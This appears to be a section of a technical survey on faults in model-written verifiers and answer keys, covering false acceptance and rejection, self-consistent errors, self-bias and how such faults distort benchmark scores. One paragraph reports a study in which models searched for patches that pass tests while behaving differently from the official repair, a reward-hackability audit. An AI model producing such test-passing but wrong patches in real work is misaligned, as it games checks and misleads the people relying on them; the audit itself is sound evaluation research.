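Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping, and Ma and colleagues give an approximate formula for the limit. Let p be the chance that one test exposes the error in a wrong program, and let ρ be the correlation between tests, which is high when they tend to catch the same programs. Then n tests are worth only as many independent tests as

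n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so the share of wrong programs that the suite catches approaches

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that p and ρ are both 0.2. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would catch nearly everything. With this correlation, they are equivalent to 4.8 independent tests and catch 66%, and a million tests would catch only 67%. The measured curves flatten in the same way. To exceed this limit, an author model has to write tests of a different kind.

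### Suites that err both ways

Newer work includes correct programs as well, and the suites turn out to be no gentler on those. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, gave coding agents 619 reports of problems in real software and had them write tests for the repair. They ran each suite on a large pool of patches (proposed repairs) that other agents had written, 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect. That is about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches for each task. Four of the agents did as follows:

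| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every incorrect patch rejected | Tasks with every correct patch accepted | Tasks with no error at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 28.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 49.4% | 22.9% | 6.0% |

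To count in the last column, the suite must also fail on the original faulty program and pass on the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol's 9.2% is the best result of the 12 agents, though its lead over the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance.

The conventional quality test for such a suite checks only this last requirement. GPT-5.6-sol's suites met it on 59.3% of the tasks, more than six times as often as they classified every patch correctly. The errors are also concentrated in some of the suites. If misses fell at random, a suite that catches 89% of incorrect patches would almost never catch all 89 incorrect patches, yet GPT-5.6-sol's suites did so on nearly half the tasks. Many of those suites must have been too strict, because few of them also accepted every correct patch.

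An agent's test suite for a bug in Caddy, a web server, made both errors. The server failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. The suite accepted the official fix, but it also accepted an incorrect patch because, unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses. It rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require. The bug report doesn't mention the order of the addresses either, so the first error is arguably a fault in the official tests. Lu and colleagues take all their labels from official tests like these. They also dropped the tasks on which most agents easily reproduced the problem, so their error rates describe difficult cases.

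Tests written by people also have gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models search, on 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the official repair. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, so a false acceptance rate measured this way depends on how hard someone has searched. Some of these differences may be harmless. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the problem report are counted.

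When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests to block the wrong patches, the official repair failed 65 of the 105 tests that ran to a verdict. The causes included a wrong import path and an assertion that stated the reverse of the documented behaviour. A model asked to make a lenient suite stricter can easily make it too strict, so Rajan discards any new test that the official repair does not pass.

### Why the direction differs

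As in the knights and knaves puzzle, a missing condition makes a verifier accept wrong answers, and an extra condition makes it reject correct ones. Which error is more common depends on where the conditions come from.

When an author model writes a verifier from instructions alone, it has to predict every form that a valid answer can take, and a valid answer passes only if it meets every condition in the verifier. Suppose a verifier has ten conditions and each wrongly rejects 3% of valid answers, independently of the others. Only 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of valid answers pass. An invalid answer is rejected if it fails any one condition, even a mistaken one. For example, the bank verifier correctly rejects an invalid answer that contains the dispute lookup, but for the wrong reason. A high TNR is therefore weak evidence that the author model understood the task.

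A finite test suite with expected outputs from a trusted solution, by contrast, errs mainly by accepting wrong programs that fail only on inputs it doesn't test. A correct program will pass as long as each input has only one right output. LiveCodeBench uses this kind of suite. The suites in SWEPatchTest are also finite, but the agents had to derive the expected behaviour from a written report. As one would expect, these suites both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

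The grid verifier fits neither description, because it computes a single answer and compares each response with it. If the computed answer is wrong, the verifier rejects correct responses to that item and accepts incorrect ones that match its answer.

Whether a model-written verifier is likely to be too strict or too lenient therefore depends on whether something trustworthy, such as a working solution, determined its expected results. If nothing did, the verifier is more likely to impose unjustified conditions; otherwise, its tests are more likely to leave gaps in coverage.

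### Generators that produce bad items

A sound verifier is no help if the item itself is useless. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, had ten models challenge each other to duels. The puzzles are checking functions like those of Haluptzok and colleagues. The proposing model writes a function and supplies an input for which it returns True. If its own solution fails, the opponent gets a point. If the solution works and the opponent finds none, the proposer gets the point. The 90 duels produced 900 puzzles:

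| Outcome | Puzzles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer's own solution failed | 358 | 39.8% |
| The opponent solved the puzzle | 431 | 47.9% |
| The puzzle had a working solution and the opponent failed | 111 | 12.3% |

The share of failed solutions ranged from 12.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.8% for GPT-5.2 at its default setting. GPT-5.2 Pro, with more reasoning, failed on 14.4%. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 wrote a row of hexadecimal numbers that was supposed to encode a phrase but didn't, so the intended solution could not work. A puzzle whose solution fails may still be solvable, but nobody has shown that it is.

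The rules of the duel reward difficulty, which surely raises the failure rate. The rate was 24.4% in the first round and between 34% and 52% in every later round. An author model told to write moderately difficult items would probably fail less often. But developers who use generators because existing tests have become too easy also want difficult items, so they will face the same trade-off.

Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, a blog post, describes a similar contest over whole benchmarks. Each model read a report on existing benchmarks and had to write a new one that frontier models find hard but can solve. Models that failed received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again. Only GPT-5.2 produced a useful benchmark. Its tasks contain bundles of travel receipts, some void or duplicated, and the model being tested must calculate the total that the employer should repay,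 in cents. The other models' tests were mostly too easy or impossible to solve. Some of GPT-5.5's tasks depended on an exact answer format or on hidden labels, so they penalised the model being tested for failing to guess these.

GPT-5.2 came last in one comparison and first in the other. The tasks differ, the settings may too, and the blog post gives no counts, so neither result is a good reason to choose or avoid a particular author model.

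A model's skill at answering questions is also not a reliable guide to its skill at designing tests. In an unrelated study with the same name, *BenchBench*, Zheng and Liu (2026) had several models design test suites and others answer them. The rank correlation between designing well and answering well was only about 0.37. Henniger and Poesia found a much higher correlation, 0.85, between winning rounds as a proposer and as a solver, but their contest makes a link likely because a proposer that can't solve its own puzzle loses the round. Zheng and Liu also found that tests with more invalid items tended to be worse at telling strong models from weak ones (a correlation of about −0.62 between invalidity and discrimination).

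A developer who selects hard items by keeping those that every model fails will also collect broken ones. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and found 695 that none of 12 models answered correctly. A manual check found defects in 27.8% of those 695, including wrong answer keys and questions with more than one defensible answer.

### Fault types and their direction

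Several of the examples below come from official verifiers that Yin and colleagues excluded from their benchmark, so these faults are not unique to model-written verifiers. An impossible item is a special case because it has no valid answer to reject. Every student loses the same point, so the differences between their scores don't change.

| Fault | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement | The bank verifier forbids a harmless lookup; one profile verifier does not properly check the name and email | An added condition causes false rejection, a missing one false acceptance |
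| Prompt and code disagree | A task's rules and its answer key differ on whether a student may leave out an argument with a default value | False rejection if the code demands more than the prompt, false acceptance if it demands less |
| Answer extraction | A verifier for cancelled bookings insists on decoding the student's raw text as JSON, a data format that the task does not require, and fails all seven valid answers | Mostly false rejection; false acceptance if the code picks up the right value from the wrong place |
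| Impossible or ambiguous item | A puzzle relies on made-up constants; a question has two defensible answers | Impossible: every student fails. Ambiguous: false rejection of the reading that the author did not intend |
| Crash counted as FAIL | A verifier catches its own error on an answer that it cannot read and returns FAIL | False rejection. The reverse also occurs: in one task a browser that did not start counted as a passed check, which causes false acceptance |
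| Unstable verdict | Repeated runs of one task's verifier on the same valid solution gave opposite verdicts | Either, varying from run to run |

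## Errors on which the author model agrees with itself

An easy way to check an answer key is to have the author model solve its own items and compare its answers with the key. This exposes careless mistakes, which the model is unlikely to repeat, but not mistakes it makes every time.

### A rule missing from the prompt

Suppose an author model writes the grid task again but forgets to tell the student to move only right or down. The verifier still assumes that rule. At 5×5, the generator might produce this grid:

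| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

With only right and down moves, every path crosses nine cells and includes at least one 9, so the lowest cost is 8 + 9 = 17, which is the verifier's answer. But the prompt doesn't forbid moving up. A student can go down the left side to the fourth row, right to the middle column, up to the second row, right to the last column and down to the corner. This path crosses 13 cells that cost 1 each, for a total of 13. Any path through a 9 costs at least 17, so 13 is the correct answer to the question as written, but the verifier marks it wrong.

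When the author model solves the item, it gets 17 and reports no fault, possibly because its own code is still in the conversation. But a fresh conversation may not help, because the two-move rule is standard in textbook versions of this problem, and the model may apply it without flagging that the prompt leaves it out.

The fault also affects only some items. On the 4×4 grid used earlier, the lowest cost is 24 with or without the rule. A path that goes up or left is at least two cells longer, so on random grids allowing those moves often doesn't lower the minimum cost, and the verifier's answer is then correct despite the fault.

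*Multi-step SWE* (2026) calls this kind of disagreement between prompt and verifier an instruction–verifier mismatch. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a real case in which the instruction was to make the web server Nginx listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The agent wrote exactly that address in the configuration file, but the verifier searched the file for "listen 8080;", didn't find it and failed the agent.

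Running the author model's own solution through the verifier doesn't reveal such a fault. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a pipeline for computer-use tasks, requires every verifier to fail the starting state and pass the reference solution, but treats this only as a test of internal consistency. A separate stage checks whether the verifier captures the instruction. In the grid task, the reference answer of 17 passes and an empty answer fails, so the faulty family would pass the consistency test.

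*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) sets a sensible rule for authors: a verifier may require only what the student can read in the instruction or find in the files it points to. However, the author model must detect its own unstated assumptions to apply this rule.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use repeated sampling to define a **self-consistent error**. They take a model's answer with randomness switched off, then draw 15 more with some randomness. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. They call every other error inconsistent.

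Among nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors on four models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

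| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much the meaning varies between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Train a classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Add a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result in the first row is nearly true by definition. These errors were selected because the answers don't vary, so a method that looks for variation can't detect them. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because right answers sometimes vary a little and then look more suspicious than the wrong ones.

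The second row is more relevant to model-written evaluations, because many pipelines have the author model review its own work. This review still gives some information about self-consistent errors, but much less than about other errors. The classifiers do better, but training them requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and a developer who uses a closed model and has no gold labels has neither.

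Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data, or biases that later training introduces.

### Do newer models still do this?

That study used models from 2024 and mostly short factual questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to repeating the size comparison on newer models. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

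GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often than GPT-4.1 on the same questions but was slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every participant's run of GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement still correlated with correctness in all of Ding's comparisons, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59).

Most author models now reason at length before they answer, which seems to make their errors rarer but more likely to repeat. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of problems that the models got wrong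 most or all of the time fell from 37% to 14%. An author model that reasons should therefore write fewer wrong labels, but asking it again is less likely to expose those that remain.

Self-agreement seems to be a poor way to choose an author model, even though a model that agrees with itself would at least apply its own rules consistently. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten frontier models produce outputs with a given property and then judge whether the outputs had it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to solve the new question. On clinical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

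### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the author model's agreement should reassure anyone. Let w be the share of wrong labels in the key. Let r be the chance that the model, solving the item again, matches a right label, and m the chance that it matches a wrong one. The share of wrong labels among those that it matches is then

P(wrong | match) = w·m / ( w·m + (1 − w)·r )

Take 1,000 items with 10% wrong labels, and suppose the model matches a right label 95% of the time. The table compares a model that rarely repeats its errors with one that usually does (all the rates are invented):

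| | m = 5% | m = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels matched, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong labels matched, out of 100 | 5 | 80 |
| All labels matched | 860 | 935 |
| Share of matched labels that are wrong | 0.6% | 8.6% |

In the first case, keeping only the matched items removes nearly all the wrong labels. In the second, it reduces the error rate only from 10% to 8.6% and discards 45 right labels. If m were also 95%, agreement would give no information about whether a label is right.

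The developer sees only the total number of matches, which is higher in the second case. The author model that confirms 93.5% of its own answer key looks more reliable than the one that confirms 86%, but its confirmed labels are wrong about 15 times as often. Mismatches are still worth examining, since 20 of the 65 in the second case are real errors.

Working out m requires some gold labels, and the available measurements differ widely. In the small sample from Afkanpour and colleagues, o4-mini kept one of its eight wrong solutions, which would make m about 13%. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found a much higher rate with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It measured how consistently the models answered 800 finance questions with known answers after changes such as rewording, translating and reordering the options.

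By the study's measure, 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones were consistent. Keeping only consistent answers therefore reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it kept most of the wrong answers. Of the consistent wrong answers, 78% were identical in every version of the question, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them. The study counts each question many times, once for each kind of change and each set-up, so the 2,014 wrong answers come from a smaller number of separate mistakes.

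These rates come from answering questions, so an author model may do better or worse when checking a verifier. A developer can estimate m for a particular kind of task by having someone label a small sample of items, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### When code computes the label

The studies so far concern answers that a model states directly. When the author model writes a program to compute the answer, some of its mistakes are easier to catch. The faulty solver described earlier skipped every path starting to the right and returned 27 for the flipped 4×4 grid. A model that works through the grid in words would probably include those paths and get 24, and the mismatch would reveal the fault. Solving the item again in words is therefore a useful check for slips in the code, as long as the item is within the model's ability.

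A worked answer is much less useful for catching a misunderstanding of the task, such as the missing rule in the 5×5 grid, because the answer will contain the same misunderstanding.

Writing several programs doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) had each of 16 models write ten programs for every task in MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python exercises, and ran the programs on generated inputs. If two programs give different outputs for a task with one right answer, at least one must be wrong.

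| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors that a disagreement revealed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error rate over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error rate where the programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

About a third of the tasks with errors showed no disagreement. When GPT-4o wrote 50 programs per task instead of ten, disagreements among them revealed 81% of the MBPP tasks with errors, up from 72%. Some of the errors on which programs agreed may be missing-rule faults in the tasks themselves, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task description can be ambiguous or its reference program wrong.

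A majority vote can also choose the wrong program. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a string problem on which GPT-4o writes a correct program 7% of the time. The model's most common mistake, forgetting to advance a counter, produces the same wrong behaviour 23% of the time. Sampling more programs therefore makes the wrong behaviour more likely to win the vote.

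In one example, a program and a checker share a mistake. The task is to choose at least as many black balls as white ones, but a program sampled from the model always chooses equal numbers. The model separately wrote a condition that a correct output should satisfy, but it misread the task in the same way and repeated the flawed calculation, so the condition accepted the program's wrong output.

A model is even more likely to repeat a mistake when it can see the faulty code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code often contain the same fault, so the code and the tests agree. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that fault detection drops from 25% to about 14% in this situation. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests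 that models wrote when shown buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

An author model should write its tests, or solve its sample items, without seeing the verifier's code. This prevents it from copying a mistake in the code, though it may still misread the task the same way it did when writing the verifier.

### Self-bias when the author is also a student

If the author model is later evaluated on its own test, it gains points by repeating the errors it made in the answer key. For example, if it put 81 days instead of 80 in the key for the date question, it will answer 81 again and pass, while another model that correctly answers 80 will fail.

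Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this effect. They define **self-bias** as the amount by which a test that a model wrote overrates that model, compared with a test that people wrote. Since one test may simply be easier than the other, they first divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

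self-bias = relative performance on its own test − relative performance on the human test

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests and the model scores 66% on the human one, a relative performance of 1.10. With a self-bias of 0.10, it would score 72% on its own test.

Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time to see where it came from:

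| Source of the bias | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question domain: the model asks about what it is good at | The model's questions, with wording and labels from another source | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style: the model understands its own wording better | Human questions and labels, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
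| Wrong labels: the model repeats its labelling mistakes as a student | Human questions, with labels from the model | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

Wrong labels are clearly the largest source of self-bias, but the percentages are rough. They are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the effects must overlap. Another limitation is that, in the first row, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and labelled the questions, which people should have done.

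Yuan and colleagues also prove that models score higher on average on tests they labelled themselves, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose model A answers 81 to the date question 90% of the time and 80 otherwise, while model B does the reverse. If A writes the label and then takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same is true of B. If A writes the label and B takes the test, their answers match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Each model's expected score is therefore 82% on its own test and 18% on the other's, although only one of them usually gives the right answer. The average advantage grows with the squared differences between the models' answer probabilities and disappears only if those probabilities are the same for every model.

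Their remedy, SILENCER, combines several author models in four steps:

1. Each model draws on the topics that all the models have proposed before it writes its questions.
2. The models reword one another's questions.
3. Each model sees the others' answers to its questions and reconsiders its labels.
4. The procedure merges the tests into one, giving more weight to those whose scores correlate well with the scores on the merged test. It recalculates the weights until they settle.

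Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-written one rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

This is a good result for ranking models, but the labels became only slightly more accurate, going from 87.7% to 89.2% as judged by o3-mini. In mathematics, with one of the two generation methods, the first three steps reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, and merging the tests with equal weights reduced it to 0.022. Most of the reduction therefore came from mixing the errors of several author models, so that no single model benefits much from its own.

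SILENCER deals with labels that a model writes directly. If a program computes the labels instead, self-bias should depend on the kind of fault. If the author model leaves the two-move rule out of the prompt, it will probably still assume the rule as a student, answer 17 and pass, while a rival that reads the prompt literally answers 13 and fails. If the fault is a wrong index in the solver, the author model has no advantage as a student, because it will answer 24 like the other models and fail. Computed labels should therefore reduce the largest part of self-bias without removing it, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

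### Models that rank themselves first

The bias can be large enough to change a ranking when the author model also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training data. All three models translated the texts into English, and each author then scored the translations of its own texts. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

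| Translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude Opus 4's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test. To separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it, Xu and colleagues also had an independent translation metric score the answers. With that metric, a model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the other two models' tests. When the model that wrote the test also graded the answers, the gap grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, so writing and grading both contributed.

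The bias depends on how well the models know the language. In another experiment with open-ended chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English but ranked themselves 0.39 and 0.18 places higher in Bemba, while GPT-4.1's self-bias was about 0.2 places in both languages. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to repetitive writing. When a model writes in a language it knows poorly, it relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then translates and recognises better than its rivals do. Keeping only the most varied texts reduced the part of the bias that comes from writing the test.

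The grading part of this result applies where a judge model gives the verdict, as with the rubrics for long reports. It doesn't apply to a verifier that compares numbers or checks rules, because such a program doesn't assess style. The writing part could apply to any task family, but a generator that fills a fixed template with random numbers leaves little room for the author model's style.

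## What verifier faults do to scores and rankings

A verifier can distort scores even when it treats every student alike. The size of the distortion follows from its TPR and TNR.

### From true accuracy to observed score

Let a be a student's true accuracy, the share of items that it answers correctly. Two kinds of answer get a PASS. Valid answers that the verifier recognises make up a × TPR of the total, and invalid answers that it lets through make up (1 − a) × (1 − TNR). The observed score is their sum:

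observed score = a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)

In the tests by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6-astra's verifiers had a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%. With those rates, students would score as follows:

| True accuracy | Valid answers passed | Invalid answers passed | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.4% | 0% | 67.4% |
| 80% | 53.9% | 1.1% | 55.0% |
| 40% | 27.0% | 3.2% | 30.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

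The 40-point gap between the middle two students shrinks to 25 points, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about three times as many items. A perfect student gets 67.4%, so a developer may wrongly think that a better student could score higher.

Rearranging the formula shows where the shrinkage comes from:

observed score = (1 − TNR) + a × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The verifier multiplies the gap in true accuracy between any two students by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.62 here. This factor is the VerifierBench score divided by 100, so a verifier that scores 62 preserves 62% of the gap. If the factor were zero, all students would get the same score, and if it were negative, the worse student would rank higher. One can also solve the formula for the true accuracy a, but only after measuring the two rates on labelled answers.

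*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in training, gives the same relation for rewards. This relation holds only if the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. In that case, two students can swap ranks only by chance. If the verifier's error rates differ between the students, the ranking itself can be wrong.

### How a better student can come second

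Suppose the grid verifier rejects any answer with a space before the number and is otherwise perfect. Student A solves 80% of the grids and student B solves 70%. B never writes the space and scores 70%. If A writes it in half of its answers, A scores 40%. A ranks below B if it writes the space in more than one answer in eight, because 7/8 of 80% is 70%.

A student can also lose its lead by being good at the wrong families. Many model-written verifiers either work well or reject everything. Suppose three of ten equally large families reject everything and the other seven have no faults:

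| | Accuracy on the three broken families | Accuracy on the seven sound families | True accuracy overall | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 90% | 60% | 69% | 42% |
| Student B | 50% | 65% | 60.5% | 45.5% |

Dropping the broken families raises both scores but leaves B ahead, because the test then no longer covers what A does best.

The format problem also affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. In its mathematics test, a model had to end with a set sentence containing its answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the checker missed correct answers in any other form, including the boxed notation that DeepSeek models typically use. Hugging Face replaced the checker and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, but the gains were uneven. The scores of DeepSeek models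 almost tripled, those of Qwen models more than doubled, and the top 20 in mathematics changed completely. The prompt included five examples of the required format, so the old scores partly measured how well models copy a format.

Changing a checker's settings can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically equal to the reference.

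When the verifier is a model, its error rates can also depend on how able the student is. In another study in the survey, the TNR of a verifier that had no reference answer fell from 68% to 17% as the students got stronger. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The drop in TNR inflates a strong student's score, while the rejection of correct answers to hard problems lowers it, because a strong student solves more of those problems. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without labelled answers.

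### What corrections did to real benchmarks

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns an English question into a database query. The system passes if its query returns the same result as one that a person wrote. Jin and colleagues found faults in 48 of 100 randomly chosen items, fixed them and ran 16 systems on both versions. Four of the systems moved like this:

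| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Correcting the reference queries raised CHESS's score from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the systems' orders before and after the correction was only 0.32. In five items, the person who wrote the reference query had forgotten to count each entry only once. CHESS avoided this mistake but originally lost points on all five. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of them and lost those points after the correction.

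Some of this movement may be chance, since a score of 81% on 100 items has a margin of error of about eight points. Jin and colleagues also had to rewrite 19 of the questions, so the systems didn't always answer the same question both times.

Elsewhere, correcting labels has changed scores much more than rankings. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture. On one part of the test, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models, but the rankings stayed roughly the same. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues in which correcting the labels of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, left the rankings unchanged. Two ImageNet models swapped places only when the share of originally mislabelled images in the test rose by six percentage points. The larger model had learned systematic labelling errors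 from its training data, and repeating them had raised its score on the uncorrected test.

Unlike these image tests, BIRD has faults in about half of its items, and the systems tested on it differed in how often they repeated those faults. A benchmark with few faults, or with faults that affect all students equally, can therefore give wrong scores and still rank students correctly.

### Difficulty filters collect faulty items

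Developers often make a test harder by keeping only the items that a strong model fails. But a model also fails an item when its label is wrong. Take 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong labels, and a model that fails 10% of the sound items and 95% of the faulty ones:

| | Before the filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 950 | 95 |
| Faulty items | 50 | 47.5 |
| Share that is faulty | 5% | 33% |

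*Hard or Mislabeled* (Guo, 2026) gives this as θ = πc/f, where θ is the share of kept items that are faulty, π is the share of all items that are faulty before filtering, c is the share of faulty items that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all items that it keeps. In the example, 5% × 95% / 14.25% = 33%.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled since the original release. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in another test got wrong. A difficulty filter is meant to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, but these made up only 11% of the images that all 66 got wrong. Most of the other correctly labelled images in that group showed several objects.

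*From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. The paper reproduces three of these questions. One refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. In the third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the answer key has checking the pulse. On each of the three, the models all gave the same answer, which differed from the key. No clinician has confirmed that the keys are wrong.

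A filter does not always have this effect. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones by hand. When one annotator labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, 10% of the labels that could be judged were wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet.

Filtering model-written task families by difficulty can select the ones with broken verifiers. About a third of the verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote in one batch rejected every answer, so every student would score zero on those families. A developer who kept the hardest third of the families would keep almost only broken ones.

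Comparing a strong model's results with a weak model's gives more information than failures alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that keeps training questions if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 points higher than the weak model's. According to the report, when the weak model does better, the answer key is often wrong but plausible. The filter also keeps questions that the weak model never solves, including any with a wrong key that neither model matches. The pipeline therefore needs its separate checks of the answers.

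*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a statistical model to the answers of many language models, relating each one's ability to its chance of passing each item, and flags items with unusual results. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method needs a set of language models that have already taken the test, so it can't replace checks made before scoring.

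### Why 1,000 items can be worth fewer than 100

Error bars on a score usually assume that the items are independent. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 25 from each of 40 task families. If one family's verifier rejects everything, its 25 items all fail together, and the last 24 add no information. Statisticians correct for this with the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of items = n / design effect

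Here n is the number of items, m is the number per family, and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same family. The formula has the same form as the one for correlated tests in a test suite. Error bars widen by the square root of the design effect. For a score near 50%:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
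| 0.2 | 5.8 | 172 | ±7 points |
| 0.57 | 14.7 | 68 | ±12 points |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | ±15 points |

The third row is a hypothetical case in which a third of the verifiers reject everything, the rest are perfect, and the student is right 80% of the time in every family. Each family's score is then either 0% or 80%. The variance between families is 0.142 and the total variance of the results is 0.249, so ρ is 0.57.

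Adding items from the same families would hardly help, because the effective number of items cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 70 here. Spreading 1,000 items over 80 families instead would raise the effective number from 68 to about 132.

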